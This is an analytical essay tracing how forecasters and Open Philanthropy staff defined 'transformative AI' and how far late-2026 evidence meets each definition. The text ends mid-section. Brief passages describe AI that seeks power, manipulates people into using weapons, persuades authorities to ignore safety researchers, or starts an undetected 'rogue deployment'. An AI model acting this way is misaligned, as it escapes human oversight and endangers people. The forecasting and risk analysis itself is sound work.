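The dates can be far apart. Suppose that in 2035 a company releases software that can do almost all office work and research very cheaply, but most countries restrict it and the world economy keeps growing by 4% a year. In 2045 competition between the great powers leads them to lift the restrictions, and none of them can realistically reimpose them. Annual growth passes 20% in 2060. Transformative AI arrives in 2035 by Cotra's definition and in about 2045 by Muehlhauser's footnote, while the transition in Karnofsky's short definition becomes unmistakable only around 2060. If the great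 powers had instead agreed on a permanent ban, Cotra's date would still be 2035, but the other two definitions would give no date.

A transformation could also be locked in before the technology behind it can pass a test like Cotra's. Installing the steam engines of 1810 wherever they were profitable would not have made the world economy grow ten times faster, because engineers still had decades of improvements to make. If Muehlhauser is right that the outcome was already guaranteed, the industrial revolution was locked in before the technology could have passed that test. Similarly, an AI system of modest ability might lock in a transformation if it gave its developers an unbeatable lead in building better systems.

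The staff still used the same forecast for all three definitions. Karnofsky based his estimate of at least 10% by 2036 on his longer definition, which AI can satisfy through its abilities alone. Muehlhauser repeated the figure in 2019 as the chance that somebody would develop transformative AI by that year, in the same note where his definition required only lock-in. Cotra cited it in Bio Anchors alongside her growth definition. Someone could consistently put a 10% chance on suitable software existing by 2036 and a 2% chance on the economy growing by 20% that year.

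## Defining it by automated research

Cotra gave forecasters a growth rate but did not list the abilities that would produce it. In 2021, in the "most important century" series on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky picked one kind of work, scientific and technological research, and argued that AI able to do all of it would be enough to transform the world. In *Most Important Century*, which collects the series in one file, he wrote that we live in unusual and unstable times and should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse instead of more of the same. AI that automates research could cause the explosion.

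### PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky used "transformative AI" to mean AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He gave the industrial revolution, the agricultural revolution and the emergence of humans as examples of transformative events.

That phrase is too vague to forecast on its own. Karnofsky clearly meant something much larger than the change from 1971 to 2021, but someone who remembers 1971 might also call the world of 2021, with its internet and smartphones, qualitatively different. A footnote refers readers to Cotra's 2020 report for a fuller definition.

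His concrete target was PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He gave this name to AI that can do essentially everything people now have to do to speed up science and technology, whether it is one system or many working together. (He apologised for the acronym, but thought it would make the series more fun to read.)

PASTA develops the research test from Karnofsky's 2016 Definition #2. That test concerned a single technology, which people later had to credit with transforming civilisation. PASTA is harder to achieve because AI must be able to do all the work of advancing science and technology, but whether it exists doesn't depend on what happens next or how historians judge it. Karnofsky kept an impact-based definition of transformative AI and paired it with a capability-based target.

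Karnofsky also sketched how developers might build PASTA with roughly the methods of 2021. The program AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves and adjusting its internal connections after each game. In principle, an AI could learn research as a similar game. Its moves would include downloading papers, designing experiments and planning manufacturing processes, and human judges would rate how much it was speeding up science. Karnofsky called this wildly impractical and thought developers would more likely train separate AIs for tasks such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, then train "manager" AIs to divide up the work and "judge" AIs to look for errors and unoriginal ideas.

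He didn't expect all this to happen in one deliberate project. Companies might build the systems for commercial reasons until some set of those systems could do everything in research that used to require a human. If so, PASTA would have no launch date, and people might notice it only some time after it became possible.

### How research would speed itself up

The argument is that computers can do only part of the work of research, so progress still depends on people, whose numbers grow slowly. An AI that could do a researcher's whole job would remove that limit. Its owner could copy it, run the copies at different speeds and delete them when they had finished.

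This would restart the feedback loop between ideas and people that Davidson had described. Some of the new ideas would make chips cheaper and improve AI training, so the same money would pay for more AIs doing research. Karnofsky thought PASTA might also edit its own "mind" and set off an intelligence explosion, but his argument didn't depend on that, because it could be enough for PASTA to be as good as people at making more PASTA.

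Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling in AI efficiency takes researchers 12 months, and each doubling lets the same budget run twice as many AI researchers. The table compares this growing AI workforce with a human workforce of fixed size.

| Work needed for each doubling | First three doublings, human researchers | First three doublings, AI researchers |
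| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the last | 12, 12, 12 months | 12, 6, 3 months |
| Twice the last | 12, 24, 48 months | 12, 12, 12 months |
| Three times the last | 12, 36, 108 months | 12, 18, 27 months |

AI researchers finish sooner in every row, but their progress accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling is less than twice that needed for the one before. In the top row, an endless series of doublings would fit into 24 months, so something outside the model, such as the supply of chips, would have to stop the acceleration. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes one parameter for how fast software improvements get harder and another for the diminishing returns to extra labour. METR describes the assumptions behind these values as basically educated guesses.

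Karnofsky saw two main ways this could end. Research might quickly lead to something like digital people (minds that run on computers), which he expected to change the world even more. Or the research might produce weapons that could wipe out humanity, such as engineered diseases or robot armies. People might use these weapons for their own purposes, or PASTA might manipulate people into using them.

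PASTA might do this if it had unintended goals, as in the accidents Karnofsky worried about in 2016. In his new example, a system gets a reward whenever its work happens to give it control of more electric power. It starts to pursue electric power directly, and its designers don't notice the difference until it has become quite powerful.

### Narrower than AGI

Karnofsky introduced PASTA partly to get rid of what he called "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI. He thought something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century. As with the 2016 definition, the AI could lack many human abilities and still count, so the belief that machines will never write good novels is no reason to doubt that PASTA is possible.

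PASTA is still a very demanding target. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of Bio Anchors for lay readers, Karnofsky listed some tasks it might involve, such as learning science from teachers, textbooks and homework as effectively as a person can, then advancing it by asking questions, doing analyses and writing papers. An AI that can learn any science from a textbook can probably learn many other things too.

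Karnofsky also had no separate forecast for PASTA, the narrower target. He relied mostly on Bio Anchors, which assumes a model about ten times the size of a human brain, trained on the hardest tasks that humans do. By his account, training such a model on tasks that each took days, weeks or months of thinking would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021. Someone forecasting AGI could have used the same calculation. So he was right that PASTA could in principle arrive before AGI, but this did little to change the dates he forecast.

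He thought specialised systems might automate science sooner. Companies might customise many AIs for different jobs and later combine them, without paying for one extremely expensive training run. AI that fell short of PASTA might also earn enough money, or make computing cheap enough, to bring PASTA closer.

### Watching for the cause

The best reason to define the milestone by automated research is that the research would cause the transformation. Beating people at a general knowledge quiz would change little, but if AI does the work of a laboratory, forecasters can explain step by step how the world might be different ten years later, and skeptics can say which step fails. Companies can also record how much of a research project their systems complete without help, long before any effect appears in growth statistics.

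Forecasters can track the share of AI research tasks that AI automates. In METR's model, software must improve by a factor of between about 4.5 and 67 for that share to rise from half to 73%. METR assumes that software was improving fivefold a year in January 2026. At that pace, the rise would take between 11 and 31 months.

But PASTA is transformative only if automated research leads to change on the scale that Karnofsky described. His summary of Bio Anchors has the same gap between what AI can do and the change that results. He wrote that the report assumes transformative AI "would (likely) follow" once someone can pay for the computing power to train AI on the key tasks.

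The main objection is that research is only one of the things that limit progress. Suppose a new vaccine takes two years to design and eight more to test, approve and manufacture. AI that designed it in a day would shorten the process from ten years to about eight, which is useful but not a new industrial revolution. The same could be true of power stations, which need land and permits, or of any invention that people are slow to adopt.

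Karnofsky's definition addresses part of this, because PASTA has to do *all* the human work needed to speed up technology, including designing manufacturing processes. The AIs could also research whatever was causing the delay, perhaps by finding ways to predict side effects without a long trial. Even if each vaccine still took eight years, a thousand could be in development at once instead of ten, given enough clinics and volunteers. But governments could still refuse to issue permits, however much research was done.

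The objection is weaker against the dangers Karnofsky described. Someone who engineers a disease doesn't need a regulator's approval or paying customers, and neither does an AI system that breaks into other computers. Delays outside research are therefore a good reason to doubt that PASTA would soon bring 30% economic growth, but they give little reason to think it would be safe.

A shortage of computing power could also limit research itself, even if talent is plentiful. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander wrote that nobody knows what happens to AI progress when AI talent far exceeds the computing power available to it, and that progress might "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

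### Cotra lowers the bar

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra repeated Karnofsky's phrase about a qualitatively different future and added that the change would come "via an explosion in science and technology R&D". This made research part of the definition, which, taken literally, excludes AI that transforms the world through surveillance or by taking over ordinary jobs. Karnofsky had allowed for both in 2016.

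She imagined PASTA as a single "scientist model" with flexible research skills, though she thought a more gradual and specialised development was more likely. In a footnote, she said it would be reasonable to call this model an AGI, whether or not it could do every task as well as people, but that she would generally avoid the term. Karnofsky had presented PASTA as possibly narrower than AGI, but her version was almost the same as AGI.

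Cotra (2022) lowered the threshold for transformative AI in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. While writing Bio Anchors, she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it was enough for AI to automate most of the work of machine learning researchers and engineers, so that AI progress became many times faster. Better AI could then automate the rest of science.

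She thought AI research would be easier to automate than other sciences. Developers can train models on huge amounts of code, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting behind it. AI could also learn a lot about coding from short tasks, which are cheaper to train on than projects that last for months. She therefore expected a smaller and cheaper model to be enough to automate AI research.

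Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, roughly tripling the odds from 0.18 to 0.54. She also gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She listed her reasons for the change roughly in order of importance, and the lower bar for transformative AI came first. The two forecasts are therefore of somewhat different events, so comparing only the percentages overstates how much her view of AI progress had changed.

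The increase also reflects more than a change of wording. Cotra gave a simplified example in which the field needs ten more years of human work to create a scientist AI, then suddenly gets AI developers that make progress ten times faster. If the AI developers appear in 2030, the scientist AI arrives in 2031 instead of 2040, so her original milestone moves nine years closer too.

The size of that shift depends on the speed-up. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limits AI developers to doubling the pace, the scientist AI arrives in 2035. Meeting the lower bar would then be a less reliable sign that the larger change was close.

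Cotra's lower bar still requires an effect, because AI progress has to speed up many times over, but that effect could at first be confined to AI companies. The rest of the world would change only after those companies' next systems had transformed other sciences and people had put the results to use.

Other forecasters now use milestones even earlier in this sequence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its original model predicted when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR, where Cotra now works, uses a later milestone, the automation of 99% of AI research and development, which it forecasts for about 2032. Neither milestone depends on a change in the wider economy.

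### AGI returns

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI with a massive economic impact to AI that transforms everything. He considered measuring this by economic growth, for example as the time between growth of 5% and 30% a year. Growth is easy to measure, but AI's abilities might increase extremely fast while bottlenecks delayed the effect on output or kept it small.

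So he measured abilities instead. His starting point was AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and his end point was AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks are anything that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so they include some of a plumber's work. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

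Davidson estimated the starting point's value in dollars. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to workers, so automating 20% of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Like Cotra, he assumed that people would use the AI wherever it was profitable.

He also quantified the feedback loop that Karnofsky had described. His best guess was that training AI for the end point would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the software) as training AI for the starting point. In his detailed model, getting from the starting point to the end point took about 12 years if only people did the research, and about five if AI helped with research and the wider economy as it improved. After he allowed for uncertainty about all the inputs, the median was three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged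 from less than one year to more than 12.

Davidson called AI that could perform about 100% of cognitive tasks "AGI", even if it was many narrow systems working together. He noted that the stated target of Bio Anchors was transformative AI, but he used the same framework to forecast AGI. His median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors, although both used the same estimates of the training required. His date was earlier because his forecast included larger budgets, AI speeding up its own development, and the chance to use enormous amounts of computing power to run the systems.

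His end point doesn't require AI to have any impact, though he thought AGI could "dramatically transform the world" if people could run enough of it. He explained that he didn't use 50% of tasks as his starting point because AI might already be having a roughly transformative impact by then. By his reasoning, transformative AI could arrive well before AGI, so 2043 could be a late date for transformative AI.

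Open Philanthropy also used "AGI" when it asked outsiders to challenge its views. In March 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on two questions. One was how likely AGI was by January 2043. The other was how likely it was, if AGI arrived by 2070, that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI system.

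The contest defined AGI as AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. This resembles the 2016 jobs test, but raises the threshold from about half of paid work to nearly all of it and adds strategic tasks, which presumably include military planning. AI could qualify before it had learned a given job, as long as someone could teach it quickly and cheaply.

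The contest and Davidson's report, published a few months apart, therefore used "AGI" to mean different things. Software that could do all the world's thinking but had no robots to work with would meet Davidson's definition. It might not meet the contest's, because building houses and harvesting crops are economically valuable tasks.

Open Philanthropy (2023) said in a footnote that AGI is a "notoriously thorny concept" to define. Its underlying aim was to understand the threat that advanced AI might pose to humanity's survival, so it also welcomed essays about transformative AI, human-level AI or PASTA. This gave entrants more choice, but an essay could be right about one of these concepts and irrelevant to another. For example, even if slow progress in robotics makes AGI unlikely by 2043, PASTA could still arrive by 2035, because AI could direct human technicians or help design the missing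 robots.

In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft reported 135 submissions and described the aim as finding new considerations about the "timeline to transformative AI", although the question had been about AGI. The judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 ranged from about 5% to 50%.

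### Back to impact for grants

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* still defines the term by impact. It keeps the 2016 standard almost unchanged, with no mention of PASTA, growth rates or the share of tasks that AI can do. The staff say they are unsure whether the changes from transformative AI will go well or badly. They might support projects such as a conference where economists study transformative AI with their own methods and a workshop on how to govern explosive growth driven by AI.

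Someone who wants to train lawyers or security engineers to work on AI risk doesn't need to know whether the first transformative system will automate scientific research or be a collection of office programs. Defining transformative AI by its impact lets Open Philanthropy fund all these projects and turn down those concerned with smaller effects.

The staff also use the term, though less exactly, to set the limits of their AI governance programme. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks. It restated this as a requirement that projects address AI's impacts "on the scale of" transformative AI. The two conditions differ, because AI that peacefully made everyone ten times richer would be transformative under the 2016 definition, but preparing for it would have little to do with preventing a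 catastrophe.

In June 2026, Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) announced a Coefficient Giving call for projects on global health and wellbeing "in an era of transformative AI", with $10–30 million to spend. The money is for research, policy and other work to help ensure that advances in AI improve people's lives, especially in low- and middle-income countries, not for building new AI tools to treat particular health problems. In this call, "transformative AI" describes a period that health funders should prepare for, and the funding doesn't depend on any particular machine having arrived.

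Staff now talk about that period as possibly close. In April 2026 George Rosenfeld, a deputy director whose area includes the Navigating Transformative AI fund, wrote to his family and friends about why AI could transform the world "in the coming years" and why its current direction worried him. Coefficient Giving published the letter the following month as *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026) to encourage more such conversations.

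## Can the definition guide action taken in advance?

Anyone who wants transformative AI to go well has to act before the transformation happens. The impact-based definition describes the world afterwards, so it may not help much when people have to decide what to do. Critics say it is too vague to plan around, and that the change it describes may come after the last chance to influence the outcome. A lawyer has criticized proposals to ban dangerous AI on similar grounds.

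### How large is "comparable"?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution ambiguous and proposed three levels of transformative AI instead. All three require "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI would bring such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to war. Transformative AI, the middle level, would affect most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also shift the basic measures of human welfare as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

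Only Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level matches Open Philanthropy's meaning. A minister who learned the term from them would prepare for a change on the scale of electricity, while one who learned it from Karnofsky would prepare for something much larger. The top level is also about as vague as Open Philanthropy's definition, because a "radical" change in measures of welfare is no easier to recognise than a "comparable" transition.

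Their wording is more useful than Karnofsky's in one way, because AI qualifies at every level if it has the *potential* to cause the change, and nobody can be certain beforehand whether a given system will. People can therefore apply the label early, but they then have to argue about whether a system has that potential. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that larger language models might plausibly lead to the middle level. A sceptic could have seen no such potential in the same models, and neither side could have proved the other wrong until much later.

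A commenter on Karnofsky's 2021 series complained that existing software might already count as transformative. The world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, the commenter noted, but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Karnofsky agreed that the term was "quite vague" and that he couldn't just give it to professional forecasters, but he hadn't seen a better way to point at something he thought was important. Cotra's tenfold threshold excludes the commenter's case.

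Cotra had also conceded to Filan that the definition wasn't concrete. It doesn't specify who will build the AI or what design they will use, so the choice of grants depends heavily on the more specific models that the staff kept in mind. Two grantmakers could accept the definition and still back very different projects if one expects a large model from a well-known company and the other expects surveillance systems run by governments.

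Describing a specific kind of system did not make it much clearer when that system would arrive. Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train one transformative model spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

A vague definition is less of a problem when a funder compares causes than when it forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. AI that mattered only as much as electricity would probably still outrank most of the American policy reforms Karnofsky compared it with. But a 50% chance of transformative AI by some year means little if readers disagree about what counts as transformative.

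### The point of no return

Even a perfectly measured growth rate might be the wrong thing to watch. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that forecasters should ask about the "point of no return", the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, though he expected them to lose influence gradually. That point might come years before or after growth in world output speeds up.

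Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities, but different abilities might cause them, after different delays. In a hypothetical case, AI able to speed up the whole economy appears in 2030, but companies need six years to design products and build factories around it. AI able to win a political struggle appears in 2031 and needs only one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2032 and the faster growth in 2036, although the economic ability appeared first.

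Kokotajlo gave several reasons why events might happen in this order. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but one AI costing a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. And an AI with bad goals might not need to seize anything at first if its only opponents were a small group of safety researchers, because it could win by persuading the authorities to keep ignoring them.

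As a historical precedent, Kokotajlo also noted that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and controlled the oceans. He thought other peoples could by then do little to change who would dominate the world. Yet world output seemed to be growing on the same trend as in antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that world population, at least, was already growing faster, at 0.18% a year by 1700 and 0.41% by 1820. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought most of his points still held.

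The precedent is weak support, and Kokotajlo warned against relying on it heavily. His argument about delays is stronger, but it shows only that the point of no return *could* come before growth speeds up. In a later review of the post he went further and wrote that most of the risk from AI comes from such scenarios. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told him that he still expected growth to speed up before that point. Christiano thought companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier technologies, so they could put each version to work in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. If he is right, growth statistics would give some warning.

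Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable, which answers part of Kokotajlo's argument. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments might keep AI out of housing and medicine. Under Cotra's definition, software that would otherwise have transformed the economy still counts, as does AI that a superpower hoards. Kokotajlo thought her definition much better than waiting for the first year in which world output doubles.

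But her assumption doesn't help with AI that is powerful and expensive. Kokotajlo imagined a human-level AI that is good at science and at predicting people, but costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. At that price it would be profitable in very few jobs, so it would fail Cotra's test, yet it might be clever enough to outwit everyone who wanted to restrain it. Her definition also misses harms unrelated to economic output. AI that made propaganda far more persuasive could ruin a society's ability to deal with later AI without adding anything to growth, even if people used it widely.

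Slow change is also a problem for the definition. The commenter on Karnofsky's series pointed out that AI could permanently change which values shape the world even if the world economy grew by only 1% a year for 150 years, which would make it about 4.4 times larger.

Muehlhauser's reading, in which transformative AI arrives when its huge impact becomes certain, fits these cases better because it doesn't require fast growth or low prices. But Kokotajlo was asking how long people can still improve the outcome. They could lose that chance first, if propaganda ruined the public debate about AI before anyone knew whether developers would build machines powerful enough to transform the world.

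The point of no return is the better deadline for a funder, but it is harder to forecast because it is also an outcome, and people might live through it without noticing. Kokotajlo accepted this drawback because he would rather start with a definition that captures what matters and work hard to make it precise than use a precise one that misses what matters. For the related question of how abruptly AI will take off, he suggested conditions that people could observe at the time, such as whether smaller failures had given warning and how many projects shared the lead.

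A funder can plan around a point of no return without knowing its date. If the funder expects growth to take off around 2040 and thinks the point of no return could fall anywhere between 2033 and 2045, it should try to have its researchers trained by 2033. Having the work ready a few years early makes it somewhat less valuable, but that is better than having it ready a few years late, when it may have lost nearly all its value.

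### A trigger for legislators

Legislators need a more exact definition. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, criticised proposed bans that define AGI as something like whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. She objected that such a rule could take effect only after the harm, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

She preferred the approach of nuclear treaties, which rely on things inspectors can measure, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Some of these figures are thresholds for inspections or export controls rather than outright bans. For AI, she suggested abilities such as replicating without human help, acquiring resources and systematically deceiving people, though only as illustrations.

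Hernandez acknowledged that courts apply vague terms all the time, but a court that confuses murder with manslaughter causes a tragedy without threatening civilisation. Companies also exploit vague rules, as multinationals do when they legally avoid most of a tax, and she thought it would be too dangerous to let developers avoid an AGI ban to the same extent. She expected policymakers working without expert help to regulate whatever was easiest to measure, probably computing power, and companies to find ways around the limit.

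Her conclusion holds in practice, though she slightly overstated the problem with outcomes. A ban on AI that "could" lead to extinction refers to a possibility, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions do, so in principle a court could apply it in advance. But the court would have to decide whether an untested system could kill everyone, which experts disagree about enormously, and any company that lost would have good grounds for appeal.

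Funders have more freedom than lawmakers. Open Philanthropy didn't have to prove in court that AI met its definition before it made a grant, and AI companies had nothing to gain by keeping their systems just short of that definition. If Open Philanthropy was wrong, it would waste money but could change its mind the following year. Karnofsky's definition can therefore be good enough for choosing a cause even if it is useless as the text of a law. Grantees who help draft laws will need a different one.

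Thresholds based on capability can also be hard to apply. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed that threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Someone who waits for PASTA before acting could overlook the same possibility.

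Nobody has a good scale for AI's abilities, either. Lewis (2026) pointed out in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, whereas no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same improvement. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model completes such tasks about half the time. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator enforcing a 24-hour limit could not have told whether the model exceeded it.

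### The definitions in late 2026

By late 2026 AI's abilities had improved greatly while economic growth remained ordinary, so whether AI counts as transformative depends on which version of the definition is used. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

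Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. Work that depends on judgement has lagged, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. PASTA would have to do all the human work of research, including judging which ideas are worth pursuing, so it has not arrived.

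Cotra's lower bar of 2022, which requires AI to automate most AI research and make progress many times faster, is closer to being met. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

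The estimated speedup is only twofold, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still saw the estimate as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner than he had thought. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. He thought the doubling ruled out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because a shortage of computing power hadn't prevented it, but such a shortage could still come later.

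The economic figures are much less dramatic. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the accompanying stock market boom. These are total increases in the level of GDP over about two years, not extra growth every year.

Cotra's definition refers to the world economy, and the American figure leaves out part of the effect on it. Data centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, which counts as output in the countries that made it. More importantly, Furman estimated the effect of building data centres, not of using them. Building a railway adds to GDP even if no train ever runs on it. Cotra's definition is about what AI does once people use it, and Furman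 called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that AI's effects on productivity growth appeared small so far, and thought the recent pickup probably reflected causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

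Higher estimates of AI's contribution are also far below Cotra's threshold, a range that starts at 20% growth a year. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. According to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026), AI could be driving about a third of American growth, which would be about 1.1 percentage points of that 3.4%.

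Existing software probably doesn't meet her definition, though published growth figures can't settle the question because, as Carollo and colleagues found, most firms use AI little or not at all. In a world economy of $100 trillion, growth of 20% instead of 3% would add $17 trillion in the first year. If existing software could do that, companies would be passing up enormous profits. Some probably are, since factories took decades to adopt electricity. But models that can't yet design a useful evaluation are unlikely to speed up the world economy tenfold, however widely people use them.

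| Version | Evidence in late 2026 | Has it arrived? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky's transition (Definition #1) | No break in growth or productivity | No visible sign |
| Muehlhauser's lock-in | Nothing that could settle the question | Unknown |
| Cotra's growth definition | Ordinary growth, limited use of AI, weak judgement | Probably not |
| Karnofsky's PASTA | Strong on checkable tasks, weaker on research judgement | No |
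| Cotra's lower bar of 2022 | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | Not yet, but the closest |
| Kokotajlo's point of no return | Nothing that could settle the question | Unknown |

Economic growth has not yet jumped, so a funder that had waited for that before working on AI risk would not have started. Yet in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" without people knowing. Kokotajlo thought this kind of danger could appear before growth accelerated, though METR's finding doesn't show that a point of no return is near.

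The best measure to watch depends on the grant. Someone who funds plans for explosive growth can reasonably follow productivity and ordinary firms' use of AI, because such growth would have to show up there. Someone who funds ways to monitor AI inside the companies that build it should follow time horizons and the speed of AI research, which are likely to change sooner.

Karnofsky suggested something similar in 2021 when he compared his forecasts to watching a pan of water. If the water has warmed from 70°F to 150°F and boils at 212°F, an observer can expect bubbles before any appear. Time horizons can track AI's progress in a similar way. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to 270, or almost seven weeks of full-time work. But nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to transform the world, so a funder could know that figure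 exactly and still not know whether such an AI would do so.

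## The dispute over the funder's timelines

In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra's 2020 report estimated a 50% chance by around 2050. The two estimates are consistent, but a funder might act with more or less urgency depending on which one it used. In December 2025 a long-standing critic charged that Open Philanthropy had based its grants on the later date, and part of the argument that followed was about what Cotra had forecast.

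### The date in Bio Anchors

The report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100, according to the wiki page *Open Philanthropy Project*. Its near-term forecast was slightly more aggressive than the one Open Philanthropy had used since 2016. Cotra circulated the report as a draft that did not yet reflect an institutional view. Karnofsky relied on it heavily in 2021. He valued it for setting rough limits on the date, as the title of his post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates.

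Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, how fast better methods would reduce that amount, and how fast developers' computing power would grow. The date is when the two lines cross. She had no direct way to estimate the first quantity, so she took a weighted average of six guesses based on biology. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* copied out her assumptions:

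| Basis of the guess | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Time for better methods to halve the need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What one brain computes in a human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Brain-sized network, short training tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Brain-sized network, medium-length tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
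| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
| What all animal brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. None of the guesses mentions economic growth.

### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has received money from Open Philanthropy. In 2021 he attacked Cotra's method, arguing that her premises were plainly false and that some unforeseen change in how people build AI would make the calculation irrelevant. He said that if he had to say which way her dates were wrong, they were too late.

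Four years later, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement had held bad beliefs about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to ruin humanity. His examples were Cotra's report, which he described as putting the median for AGI 30 years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, that put the risk at about 5%. He believed that these views "were in control of funding" and that the organisation had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He recalled its staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the outlook MIRI would have to address if it wanted money.

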